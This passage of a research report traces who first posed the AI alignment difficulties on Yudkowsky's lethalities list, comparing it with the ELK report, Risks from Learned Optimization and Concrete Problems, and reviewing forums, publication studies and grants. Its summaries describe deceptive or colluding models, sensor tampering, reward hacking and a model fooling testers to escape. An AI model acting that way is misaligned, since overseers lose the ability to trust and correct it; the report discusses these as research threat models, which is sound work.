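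Christiano replied that Soares had not described anything definite enough to test. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities without further training by its developers. It might search internally for good plans, patterns of thought might compete inside it, it might reason about how to think better, or it might use new algorithms with their own risks. He thought some of these were real problems, but he did not see why any of them would defeat ARC's approach. He asked for an example of AI thinking that would make an honest reporter fail.

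Another participant objected that stating the difficulty concretely might be the hard part, in which case ARC would keep solving the parts that were easy to describe. Christiano answered with an imaginary conversation in which a cryptographer wants to stop attackers from intercepting messages, and a sceptic calls this a distraction because the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano accepted that a deeper problem could lie behind the particular ones, but he thought people should be able to give an example of it.

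The ELK report is hard to dismiss as MIRI's research in new vocabulary, because Soares, who ran MIRI, thought ARC's approach missed the main point. But he was mostly criticising ARC's hopes of a solution. He agreed that an AI's concepts might become impossible to interpret, and expected this to happen more suddenly than Christiano did. The dispute is therefore better evidence that Christiano judged solutions independently than that he found the problem independently.

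### What his disagreements are evidence of

Christiano probably did not arrive at the report's central problem independently of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He had known people at MIRI for years before the report, the problem had been on Arbital since about 2015, and the report cites the relevant pages. Only unusually good evidence, such as notes dated before he encountered the idea elsewhere, would show that he found it without any help from them.

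Christiano's long record of disagreeing with MIRI still matters. He had rejected its estimates of the danger, its reading of evolution and its objections to his own methods. He and his co-authors also set aside several subjects that MIRI had spent years on, including decision theory, the meaning of agency and the complexity of human values. Because he didn't accept everything MIRI said, his decision to keep ontology identification and spend much of ARC's early effort on it is some evidence that the problem is important.

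Choosing well among problems that other people have posed is still a different ability from posing them, and Yudkowsky's claim was mostly about posing them. The smaller arguments in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore matter more here than its central one. As far as anyone has shown, neither the robber who steals only when he cannot be caught nor the translation that grows with the size of the AI came from anyone at MIRI. Nobody seems to have asked for the report, which came out of the theoretical work that Christiano had left OpenAI to do.

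It is harder to know whether he would have been doing that work if Yudkowsky had never existed. With his interests, he might have come to AI safety through cryptography or machine learning, perhaps some years later. But his earliest easily found writing on untrustworthy AI is on the forum that Yudkowsky founded.

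## The lists compared item by item

In June 2022, soon after Yudkowsky published the lethalities list, Hubinger replied that it was "ridiculously unfair" to complain that nobody else had written it. He was confident that earlier texts contained every core technical idea in it, and he named a text for nearly all of the first 36 points. He credited himself, Christiano, Scott Garrabrant, and Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and had published the essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles* in 2020.

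### Where Hubinger found each point

| Earlier text | Points of the lethalities list | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | 8, 10, 13, 14, 16, 17, 19 | 7 |
| The same paper together with a post on robustness | 21, 22 | 2 |
| The same paper for one half, an essay by Hubinger for the other | 24 | 1 |
| Other texts by Hubinger | 3, 5–7, 23, 25–33, 36 | 15 |
| Ngo's essays | 1, 2, 4, 15 | 4 |
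| A post by Garrabrant | 12, 35 | 2 |
| The ELK report | 18, 20 | 2 |
| Another essay by Christiano | 9 | 1 |
| None, because the point answers "a particular bad plan" | 11, 34 | 2 |

Hubinger used the 2019 paper for all or part of ten points and the ELK report for two. He listed point 4 twice, once under Ngo's essays and once as an answer to a bad plan. Another commenter thought the second entry was too dismissive, because Yudkowsky also argued in point 4 that there is a time limit, since weaker companies will catch up even if the leading ones hold back.

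Hubinger and Garrabrant worked at MIRI, while Ngo and Christiano did not. Hubinger named a source for 34 points. For 27 of them, the source was a text that he or Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote, and for the other seven it was a text by Ngo or Christiano. The mapping is good evidence that people other than Yudkowsky had published these ideas, but much weaker evidence that people outside MIRI had.

The numbers also depend on which texts Hubinger knew best. He usually cited one source per point, most often his own work. In point 19, for example, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that guarantees the safety of people outside the picture. Hubinger matched this point to the 2019 paper, but it is closer to the vault example in the ELK report. For points 30 and 33, Hubinger cited his own account of Chris Olah's views, so those ideas may have come from Olah, who, as far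 as anyone knows, never belonged to MIRI.

### The spot-check

Hubinger then tested his mapping by drawing three random numbers from 1 to 36, and got 32, 34 and 15. He had classed 34 as an answer to a bad plan, so he replaced it with a new draw, 14. For each point, he quoted Yudkowsky and the earlier text side by side, and a commenter sympathetic to Yudkowsky judged the matches.

In point 14, Yudkowsky argued that some problems may first appear only when a system is already dangerous. For example, an AI has no real option of killing and replacing its programmers until it is powerful enough to succeed. Hubinger's group had written in 2019 that a deceptive model might look for signs that nobody could modify it any longer, such as a good opportunity to turn against its programmers. The commenter accepted this match and called the 2019 scenario a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general idea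 that different difficulties appear at different levels of ability.

Point 15 is about the speed of AI development. Ngo had written that people would be less able to react if it was fast. He noted that several game-playing systems, including AlphaGo, had gone rapidly from top amateur level to superhuman play after a long period of development. He also asked whether making an AI more intelligent by some amount δ would improve the best successor it could build by more than δ. If the first gain is 10 units and each gain produces another that is 20% larger, the total grows without limit, but if each is 20% smaller, the gains add up to only 50 units.

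Yudkowsky argued that a fast gain in capability may break many of the conditions that keep a system aligned at about the same time. The commenter observed that Ngo's passage was only about fast gains but didn't object much to the match. That seems generous, since the simultaneous failures are what make point 15 a separate difficulty. Ngo may have discussed them elsewhere in his essays. Hubinger had checked and found that Ngo covered the topic mainly in a different essay from the one Hubinger had first cited, and he changed his link to the whole series.

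The commenter rejected the match for point 32. Yudkowsky had argued that words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a system that imitated people's words well enough to be powerful would need to contain potentially dangerous intelligences that could figure people out. In the passages he quoted, Hubinger had discussed whether imitation could compete economically with other ways of training AI. Both arguments concern imitating people, but they are different.

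The commenter first said that Yudkowsky meant something different in all three cases, but ended up rejecting only one. A stricter judge might have rejected two. Three cases are too few to say much about the other 31, because if half of Hubinger's 34 matches were good, a random sample of three would contain at least two good ones half the time.

### The difficulties Hubinger added

Yudkowsky replied by inviting Hubinger to name further difficulties, preferably ones Yudkowsky had not invented himself. His remark there about "trenchcoats" meant that many of the field's apparent authors were really him in disguise. He didn't say which ideas he meant, so readers can't check the remark. It does show that Hubinger's mapping could support either side, because anyone who thinks MIRI's researchers mostly passed on Yudkowsky's ideas will see 27 points from MIRI authors as evidence of his influence.

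In reply, Hubinger listed five difficulties "off the top of my head". Two are the limits of adversarial training and the possibility that a model has hidden its deception cryptographically. The other three also concern hopes developers might have for a technical solution.

Hubinger cited Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to argue that tools for inspecting models cannot, in general, establish how a model will behave. The theorem implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print the word "attack". Somebody could add an instruction to any program that prints nothing, making it print "attack" when it finishes. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes, and Alan Turing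 proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Hubinger allowed that a checker may still be able to confirm a feature of a program's internal workings that guarantees good behaviour. For example, a program with no print instruction can never print "attack". The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a neural network that takes inputs of limited size and always finishes in a fixed number of steps, because somebody could in principle test it on every input, although this would take far too long.

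Another difficulty arises when a model itself searches for a method of doing its task. Developers might penalise slow computation because they expect the fastest method to be an honest one. But the penalty applies to the time the model spends finding a method as well as the time it spends using it. Suppose one method answers a question in 1 second but takes 100 seconds to find, while another answers in 10 seconds and takes 20 to find. The model does better with the slower method, which needs 30 seconds in total instead of 101, so the penalty fails to select the fastest method.

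The last concerned myopic models, which care only about their present step and so seem to have no reason to deceive anyone for a later advantage. Hubinger argued that such a model might do so anyway if it cooperates with other versions of itself. Each copy may expect the others to choose as it does. If they all help one another by hiding what they know, each benefits, so even a copy that cares only about its own step may join in.

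The argument about copies resembles Yudkowsky's point 35, that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. The two arguments about inspecting models extend point 17, in which he complained that nobody can verify a system's inner properties with existing methods. Hubinger argued that some problems would remain even with perfect tools. The problem with penalising slow computation has no real counterpart on Yudkowsky's list.

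Yudkowsky did not claim to have invented any of the five. He called his own difficulties more central and said that many people would benefit from reading a list of 100 "noncentral difficulties".

### The ten difficulties in the ELK report

Christiano made a similar comparison for his own work in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He claimed that the ELK report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones on Yudkowsky's list. He estimated that about half of these ten overlapped with the list and thought the rest were, if anything, more important. He gave the ten in a footnote but didn't say which overlapped, so the ratings below are this report's own. "Large" means that Yudkowsky made essentially the same argument, "partial" that he made some of it, and "small" that he only discussed the same subject.

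| Difficulty, as Christiano described it | Nearest lethality | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that can tamper with sensors can satisfy a goal defined by what they show | 18, 19 | Large |
| The tampering may rely on facts or ways of thinking so unfamiliar that people could not recognise it even after long study | 30, 36 | Large |
| Training may find opaque models of the world more efficiently than scientific reasoning can, so AI may know things people don't even when it tries to help them | 33 | Partial |
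| People make errors in judging an AI, and it learns to reproduce them | 20 | Large |
| Even if the training data contain no errors, an AI can reuse its existing model of people to predict their judgements | 20 | Partial |
| Even an AI with no model of people may find it easier to learn one than to translate an alien picture of the world | 33 | Small |
| Most known ways to train an AI on questions people can't answer seem to reach only those they could answer with far more computing power | 30 | Small |
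| Games that reward honesty need sufficiently hard training tasks, and no existing proposal ensures this | 31 | Small |
| Some bad actions have no consequences that people can recognise for many years | 29 | Partial |
| If a model searches for its own methods, a penalty on slow answers may favour slow methods that it can find quickly | 16 | Small |

Three of the ten overlap heavily with Yudkowsky's list and three more overlap in part. The count is therefore between three and six, depending on how strictly overlap is judged, so Christiano's estimate of half is reasonable.

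The three rows about human judgement show what the ELK report adds, since each later difficulty would remain after a natural response to the one before it. Using only error-free ratings would deal with point 20, but not with the dishonest reporter, which draws on the AI's existing model of people. Developers might then try an AI that has no such model. But if the AI's picture of the world is complex and alien enough, learning about people from scratch may still be easier than translating that picture for them.

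Even if a difficulty is missing from the lethalities list, Yudkowsky may already have written about it. The ELK report traces its central problem, the dishonest reporter, to one of his Arbital articles, although the list mentions only part of that problem. Finding out what other people added requires comparing their work with everything Yudkowsky had written by then, which neither Hubinger nor Christiano attempted.

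The last row also matches one of Hubinger's five additions. Christiano and Hubinger therefore both named a difficulty that Yudkowsky had left out, but they may not have found it independently, because Hubinger had worked under Christiano and read his essays.

### The five concrete problems

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The ratings in this table are again this report's own, on the same scale.

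| Concrete problem | Nearest lethality | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | 23, 24 | Small |
| Reward hacking | 18, 20 | Large |
| Scalable oversight | 28–30 | Partial |
| Safe exploration | 3, 10 | Partial |
| Distributional shift | 10, 12 | Large |

Reward hacking closely matches point 18, because a robot that switches off its vision and an AI that replaces the people who rate it both corrupt the signal they are supposed to earn. The lists overlap only partly on oversight. Amodei and his co-authors worried that proper checks cost too much, whereas Yudkowsky thought people would be unable to check a powerful system's plans however much they spent. On safe exploration, both texts start from the fact that some mistakes are too harmful to learn from. But the robot in the 2016 paper might damage itself or its surroundings, while Yudkowsky was thinking of an error that would kill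 everyone.

No point on the lethalities list is really about side effects. This is odd, because Yudkowsky counted "low impact" among his own ideas in the same month. Someone who had read only the list might have concluded that he had never thought of low impact.

Four of the five concrete problems have at least a partial match on Yudkowsky's list, but most of his list has no match among the five. The 2016 paper does not discuss a trained system acquiring a goal of its own, developers racing one another, or an AI learning to hide its bad thoughts from a detector.

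### What a match can show

Matches of this kind show that an idea was already in print by June 2022. Several readers also had the impression that little in Yudkowsky's list was new. One wrote that they had not learned much from it, and another agreed that little of it was unpublished but valued having so many reasons in one short text. A third, who had argued against MIRI's plans on the SL4 mailing list in 2004, said they had made a somewhat similar list. If that list was as broad as Yudkowsky's, it would be better evidence against his claim about writing the whole list than matches from separate texts.

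Matches cannot show where an idea came from. Hubinger's table would look the same whether he and his colleagues had worked everything out themselves or had learned it all from Yudkowsky and published it first. The texts he cited were older than the lethalities list, but none seems to be older than 2018, and by then Yudkowsky's Arbital articles had been online for years.

One researcher accidentally came closer to a proper test. When the lethalities list appeared, they privately wrote down their disagreements with it before Christiano published his objections, so the researcher could not have copied his. They later found a lot of agreement between the two. Both thought, for instance, that Yudkowsky's emphasis on the first critical try understated how much people could learn from earlier failures. But the researcher and Christiano might have discussed these questions before, and the private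 notes were about flaws in Yudkowsky's arguments rather than difficulties in alignment.

The number of matches also depends on how broadly one defines each idea. If the idea is that an AI might deceive people, a single earlier paper covers points 13, 17, 18 and 31. If a match must include Yudkowsky's particular mechanism or example, few of his points have a match. Hubinger and his critic could therefore disagree about point 32 even if they agreed on what both texts said.

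In the spring of 2026, a reader who doesn't work on alignment reviewed Yudkowsky's list to see how it had held up. In point 8, Yudkowsky had argued that the best algorithms for problems people want solved will also work on problems they don't want solved, just as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. The reader thought this had turned out to be wrong in the way that mattered, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular tasks, and models' trained skills were improving much faster than their other skills.

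Another participant replied that software engineering, one of those skills, was among the abilities people should not want AI to have, and argued that models trained to be good software engineers also become good lawyers. They took Yudkowsky to mean that any system able to do enough useful work, such as alignment research, would also be good at things people would rather it could not do, not that training in one skill improves every other skill. The reader conceded having overstated Yudkowsky's claim but still thought it was wrong. Since two people could still disagree about what point 8 means after four years, it is hard to be confident that *Risks from Learned Optimization* had already made the same point in 2019, as Hubinger thought.

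### Whether anyone can say what is central

Yudkowsky's reply to Hubinger depends on some difficulties being more central than others. His own emphasis is one way to judge which are central. In the text that MIRI hosts, he wrote that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. Hubinger called this "a common concept" and cited an essay of his own. By that measure, other people were already discussing the most central difficulty on the list.

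Christiano thought the choice of which ideas count as important came mostly from Yudkowsky's "idiosyncratic intellectual focus". If so, other people might not produce the same list simply because they were interested in different questions. But Christiano's own standard has a similar weakness. He considered the half of his ten that didn't overlap more important because it was more relevant to realistic alignment strategies, and he was relying on his own judgment of which strategies were realistic.

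Even people who share Yudkowsky's pessimism don't all choose the same difficulties. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023) gives ten reasons to expect disaster. Its author had been citing the lethalities list but thought it emphasised particular technical problems over "the basics". The first reason is that an AI capable of science and engineering would probably outperform people by a wide margin immediately or very soon. Another commenter had complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky never properly argued that an AGI would try to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had told his readers to learn that part elsewhere, so a list of what is most central to the danger might well start with material he left out.

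A difficulty could also count as central if it is general enough to include many others. Yudkowsky called point 17 a "superproblem" of point 16, and by this standard Hubinger's arguments about inspecting models would be special cases of point 17. But this standard rewards vague writing, because a difficulty stated vaguely will seem to include almost everything, while a precise one will look minor. The 2026 reader complained that Yudkowsky's arguments relied heavily on phrases such as "far out-of-distribution" and "sufficiently powerful" without indicating how far or how powerful.

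It would be more useful to ask how much safer solving a particular difficulty would make people. The answer depends on how AI develops. Points 10, 12 and 15 matter most if developers have to align a weak system and then rely on it after a large jump in ability. Christiano saw no need for such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. The 2026 reader agreed, and thought that methods that work on one model only have to carry over to the next. By spring 2026, the reader had seen no sudden jump like the one in point 15.

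Others replied that danger need not rise steadily with ability. A model only slightly better than a harmless one might be the first that can fool its testers and escape. There was a similar dispute over point 23, in which Yudkowsky argued that a system good at pursuing goals will tend to resist correction. The 2026 reader observed that AI agents accepted changed instructions mid-task. But Yudkowsky had written that some of the reasoning behind such resistance may appear only at high levels of intelligence. People can therefore agree about how present models behave and still disagree about which difficulties are central.

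This also affects how much other authors' omissions matter. They were right to leave out point 8 if it is false, but they may have missed something important if it is true and will matter only in more powerful systems.

The fairest test would be to count how many proposed solutions each difficulty defeats. Yudkowsky suggested something like this when he wrote that point 16 was enough to "trash entire categories of naive alignment proposals". Some difficulties he left out would also score well on this test. The ELK report's argument about error-free judgements undermines any plan that relies only on training an AI with correct human answers, and Hubinger's argument about adversarial training undermines any guarantee based on testing alone.

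People would still disagree about which proposals to count. Christiano thought the lethalities list did not engage with the most serious hopes for alignment, and Hubinger described three of its points as answers to bad plans. But judges could choose the proposals before seeing the difficulties, and then assess the difficulties without knowing who had written them. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the claim that Hubinger's five difficulties were less central is only Yudkowsky's opinion.

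## Shared forums and publication records

When two authors list the same difficulty, they may both have read about it on the same website. Yudkowsky or people close to him started most of the main venues for early discussion of alignment. His ideas could therefore easily reach the people who wrote the three documents, although using a forum doesn't show what someone learned there.

### From SL4 to the Alignment Forum

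Yudkowsky created the SL4 mailing list "around 2001", according to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000, which is more likely to be right because it refers to a particular email. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four". In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member explains that Yudkowsky thought most people could not reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew, so he split the list off from an older one to let people discuss the most shocking ideas. One important question was whether AGI would be safe by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced this member, though not everyone.

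Yudkowsky also had some control over what people discussed on SL4. His message to members, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002), described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list.

According to the LessWrong Wiki, Yudkowsky often complained that other members of SL4 could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He went largely quiet to work on AI safety himself, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He did this on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing in November 2006. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, he founded LessWrong in early March 2009, with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first content. LessWrong therefore served partly to teach future alignment researchers through Yudkowsky's essays. MIRI hosted and maintained the site for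 some years, until a new team rebuilt it in 2017 and 2018 with money from donors.

Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material on Arbital, a site built in the mid-2010s by a small start-up led by the software engineer Alexei Andreev. MIRI ran the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical research that opened in 2014, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 and moved the older forum's posts there. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum directly, but their posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment.

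Of the three documents, *Risks from Learned Optimization* has the closest connection to the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, because it was published both as a paper and as a series of posts there. ARC released the ELK report as a shared online document and announced it on both sites, where people debated it at length. *Concrete Problems* came out as a preprint, and Google and OpenAI announced it on their own blogs. LessWrong users have discussed it too, but it was written mainly for other readers.

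Earlier versions of the 2019 paper's central idea had appeared in several of these venues. *Mesa-Optimization*, by Rice, Bensinger and Bloom, dates Wei Dai's SL4 message to 31 December 2003 and the Arbital page on daemons to about 2016, but doesn't show that any of the later authors had read Dai's message. Given these dates, the idea could have passed from one person to the next, or several people could have had it independently.

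### How a forum makes its users think alike

Forums can give people a common vocabulary. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes how online communities and research centres developed ideas about AI risk in the 2000s, and says this led to more standardised terms. A name makes a problem easier to notice and discuss, but it can also carry assumptions. Hubinger's group inherited the problem known as "daemons" but replaced the term, partly because of the assumptions it carried.

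Shared examples spread in the same way and are easier to trace. Two people who have never met might both worry that an AI will misunderstand its instructions, but they are unlikely to both use a strawberry as their example.

Christiano co-wrote two of the three documents and commented on drafts of the other. *Concrete Problems* and the ELK report both thank Holden Karnofsky. People who comment on many drafts can make the documents more alike by introducing the same idea into several of them or by persuading several authors to remove an idea the commenters dislike. Published acknowledgements rarely show which of these happened.

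Forums also influence which problems people notice. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of LessWrong, explains that moderators review every newcomer's first contribution and that experienced users' votes count for more. If a veteran's vote counted for five and a newcomer's for one, three veterans could outvote 14 newcomers. A problem that veterans find dull may disappear from view without anyone having argued against it. The same system can also draw attention to a careful argument that most readers would have skipped.

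Prizes have a similar effect. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed presented at Princeton, lists prize competitions as one of four main sites of the field's culture, along with online community-building, forecasting and research. Early in 2022 ARC offered prizes for solutions to the ELK problem and received 197 proposals. The number of entries shows that the problem interested people, but because ARC had chosen it, the entries are not 197 separate judgements that it matters.

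### Dissent on the same forums

Hubinger and Christiano both published their objections to Yudkowsky's claim on the site he had founded. A good objection adds more to a forum than repeating a post does, and may start a long discussion. Knowing an argument well also helps people find its flaws, so years of reading Yudkowsky can make someone a better critic of him, as seems to have happened with Christiano.

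AI safety researchers disagree more than outsiders may suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive and what could go wrong. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to standard views than expected. That finding depends partly on the interviewer's expectations, and 17 people are too few to show how common each view is.

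People on a forum may also change their minds together because of an outside event. *From Paperclips to Bombs* covers 884 LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A program classified each post by whether it was more like 32 sentences the researchers had written about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence turning the Earth into paperclips, or 32 about tangible risks, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. After the release, posts shifted towards tangible risks. Most authors wrote about both kinds, so the forum had not split into camps. Users may have influenced one another, but they had also all seen ChatGPT.

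Debate within a forum tests some assumptions more than others. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued for years about how quickly AI would improve, but both expected AI to become powerful enough for the question to matter. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual world, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is having colleagues who do not already share the field's main concern.

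### What studies of publications have measured

The largest study of who works with whom is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They wanted to know how far AI safety researchers were cut off from AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as bias. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model as a second filter. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the remaining papers.

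Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category. A safety researcher could reach an ethics researcher within five steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. This is good evidence of a divide, though 2,328 of the 4,564 authors had matched keywords from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors provide weaker evidence. They lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration would exist without any divide.

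None of the three documents is in this sample, which excludes preprints and everything before 2020. But *Concrete Problems* affected how Roytburg and Miller defined the field, because they took safety keywords from surveys that discuss its five problems. They also wrote that the paper turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical agenda, but they cannot test this claim with their network. For the link between reward hacking and Yudkowsky, they cite a book that he and Soares published in 2025, nine years after *Concrete Problems*.

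*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) accepts that Roytburg and Miller found fairly insular communities but argues that such data cannot show whether the communities' ideals conflict. It also calls their result "citation homophily", although Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors and deliberately avoided citations. Citations would be more useful than co-authorship for tracing influence, because they point from a later work to an earlier one. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used groups of papers linked by citations to find work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Even so, citations rarely record the conversations that gave an author an idea.

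Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, compared the topics of 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers, and then sorted the texts into five groups without using the authors' names. In a group about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, the four most prolific authors included Steinhardt with 20 articles, Hubinger with 14 and Christiano with 13. Each of the three documents has at least one of these three people as a co-author.

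That shows a common interest, but the method would give the same result whether the authors had learned from one another or had never met. Yudkowsky is not among the five most prolific authors in any group. Much of his writing was on LessWrong and Arbital, which Kirchner and colleagues left out when they sorted the articles. So counting articles can miss someone many of the authors had read.

They also trained a program to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cited. Given one of each, it would pick out the alignment paper about three times in four. Alignment research therefore has a recognisable subject or style, but it is not completely different from the work it cites.

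The way researchers choose a sample can make a field look more unified than it is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scores by hand the philosophical positions of 94 papers, a sample built from four highly cited "seed papers" on training AI with human feedback. Each seed paper shares at least one author with *Concrete Problems*. This sampling method is reasonable for studying the field's dominant ideas but poorly suited to finding people who reached similar ideas elsewhere.

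Studies of the field's growth are no better at identifying influence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports a growing number of publications each year since 2016 and maps which terms appear together in abstracts. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) covers 323 events and finds that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, though the early figure represents only six of nine events. The post also warns that the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched. It describes a clear line from *Concrete Problems* to a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. That is plausible, since Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both, but the data are dated events, which do not measure influence.

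### Links between the authors

No known study measures the links between the people who wrote these three documents. Co-authorship alone would be a poor measure. The documents have 13 authors in total, because Christiano co-wrote two. A small map made by hand, linking people only if they wrote one of the documents together, puts the eight people who wrote *Concrete Problems* and the ELK report in one group, and Hubinger and his four co-authors in another. This makes the 2019 paper look independent of Christiano, even though it cites seven of his works.

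Including the authors' other papers creates a different problem, because it places *Concrete Problems* closer to Yudkowsky than *Risks from Learned Optimization* is, the opposite of what the authors' histories suggest. Christiano had written papers with Yudkowsky, so his co-authors on *Concrete Problems* are all within two steps of Yudkowsky, including Dan Mané, who has no known history with MIRI. Hubinger had the idea for *Risks* at MIRI, but in 2019 he seems to have been three steps away, through Garrabrant and Soares.

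A researcher could learn more from dated texts, by finding each author's earliest statement of each difficulty and checking whether that author had already commented on, cited or replied to an earlier version. Much of the material is available in Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, which includes 223 Arbital pages, more than 28,000 LessWrong posts and 39 posts from Steinhardt's blog. Their list of sources does not include SL4 or Christiano's own blog.

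A comparison group would help separate influence from common interest. Suppose 40 of 100 machine-learning researchers who joined LessWrong later wrote about reward hacking, compared with 30 of 100 similar researchers who never joined. Joining would then explain about ten of the 40, and the rest would probably have written about it anyway. But people who join may have been more interested in the subject from the start, so a study would also need to compare what they wrote before and after joining.

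Private conversations would still be missing. Authors could partly make up for this by releasing earlier drafts with the comments attached. Such drafts and comments may still exist for the ELK report, since ARC released it as a shared online document.

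## Shared funders and grant records

Researchers who never use the same websites may still depend on the same donors. A donor can decide who can work on a subject full-time, and can introduce those people to one another. Besides Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the relevant donors are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later co-founded FLI. Grant records seldom show what a recipient believed, but they are dated, and money that arrived after a document came out cannot have paid for the work in it.

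### Who received money, and when

Tallinn alone paid for a conference on AI that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Elon Musk then promised $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and about 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. On 1 July, Tegmark announced 37 winning teams on FLI's behalf in *And the winners are…* (2015) and expected most to start by September. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the size of the grant it recommended for each team, including two grants for people at MIRI and one each for Christiano, Steinhardt and Steinhardt's supervisor, Percy Liang.

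Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to Musk's money and soon began to make larger grants. The largest in the table below went to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the reasons at length. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, publishes the month of each award. MIRI's first grant came in August 2016, two months after *Concrete Problems* came out, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Steinhardt had his own research group at Berkeley by the time of the award in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. ARC's first grant came in March 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*. MIRI's February 2019 grant was partly for internships and a summer fellows programme, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence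 Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

The first five grants in the table come from FLI's programme and the rest from Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Record | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Benja Fallenstein at MIRI | $250,000 | Future of Life Institute | Before all three documents |
| July 2015 | AI Impacts, then a project at MIRI | $49,310 | Future of Life Institute | Before all three |
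| July 2015 | Christiano | $50,000 | Future of Life Institute | Before *Concrete Problems* and the ELK report |
| July 2015 | Liang at Stanford | $255,160 | Future of Life Institute | Before *Concrete Problems* |
| July 2015 | Steinhardt, for a summer school | $88,050 | Future of Life Institute | Before *Concrete Problems* |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | Good Ventures | After *Concrete Problems*, before *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
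| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | After *Concrete Problems*, before the ELK report |
| July 2017 | Liang's group at Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years | Open Philanthropy | After *Concrete Problems* |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | Before *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition in November | Open Philanthropy | Partly before *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
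| December 2019 | Steinhardt's group at Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years | Good Ventures | After *Concrete Problems* |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 over two years | Open Philanthropy | After *Risks from Learned Optimization* |
| March 2022 | ARC | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy | After the ELK report |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 over two years | Good Ventures | After the ELK report |

MIRI also received $150,000 in June 2018 to help programmers move into AI safety, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*. In total, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, roughly half of what OpenAI got in a single grant. MIRI came to depend more on this donor over those years. The first grant was worth about a quarter of its annual budget, and the second was meant to supply about half. After the 2020 grant,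 MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy to cover about 60% of its spending for two years.

Tallinn's giving is harder to trace to particular authors. The *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Peter Thiel as the main early funders of the field. He gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) from 2017 and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund from 2019. His grants, many of them for AI safety, totaled between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mostly because the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen. BERI gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020, but the money may not have been Tallinn's, because BERI had already handed his grantmaking over to the new fund. It is unclear how much he gave to MIRI before 2019, or whether he paid for any of ARC's first year.

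### Friends and technical advisors

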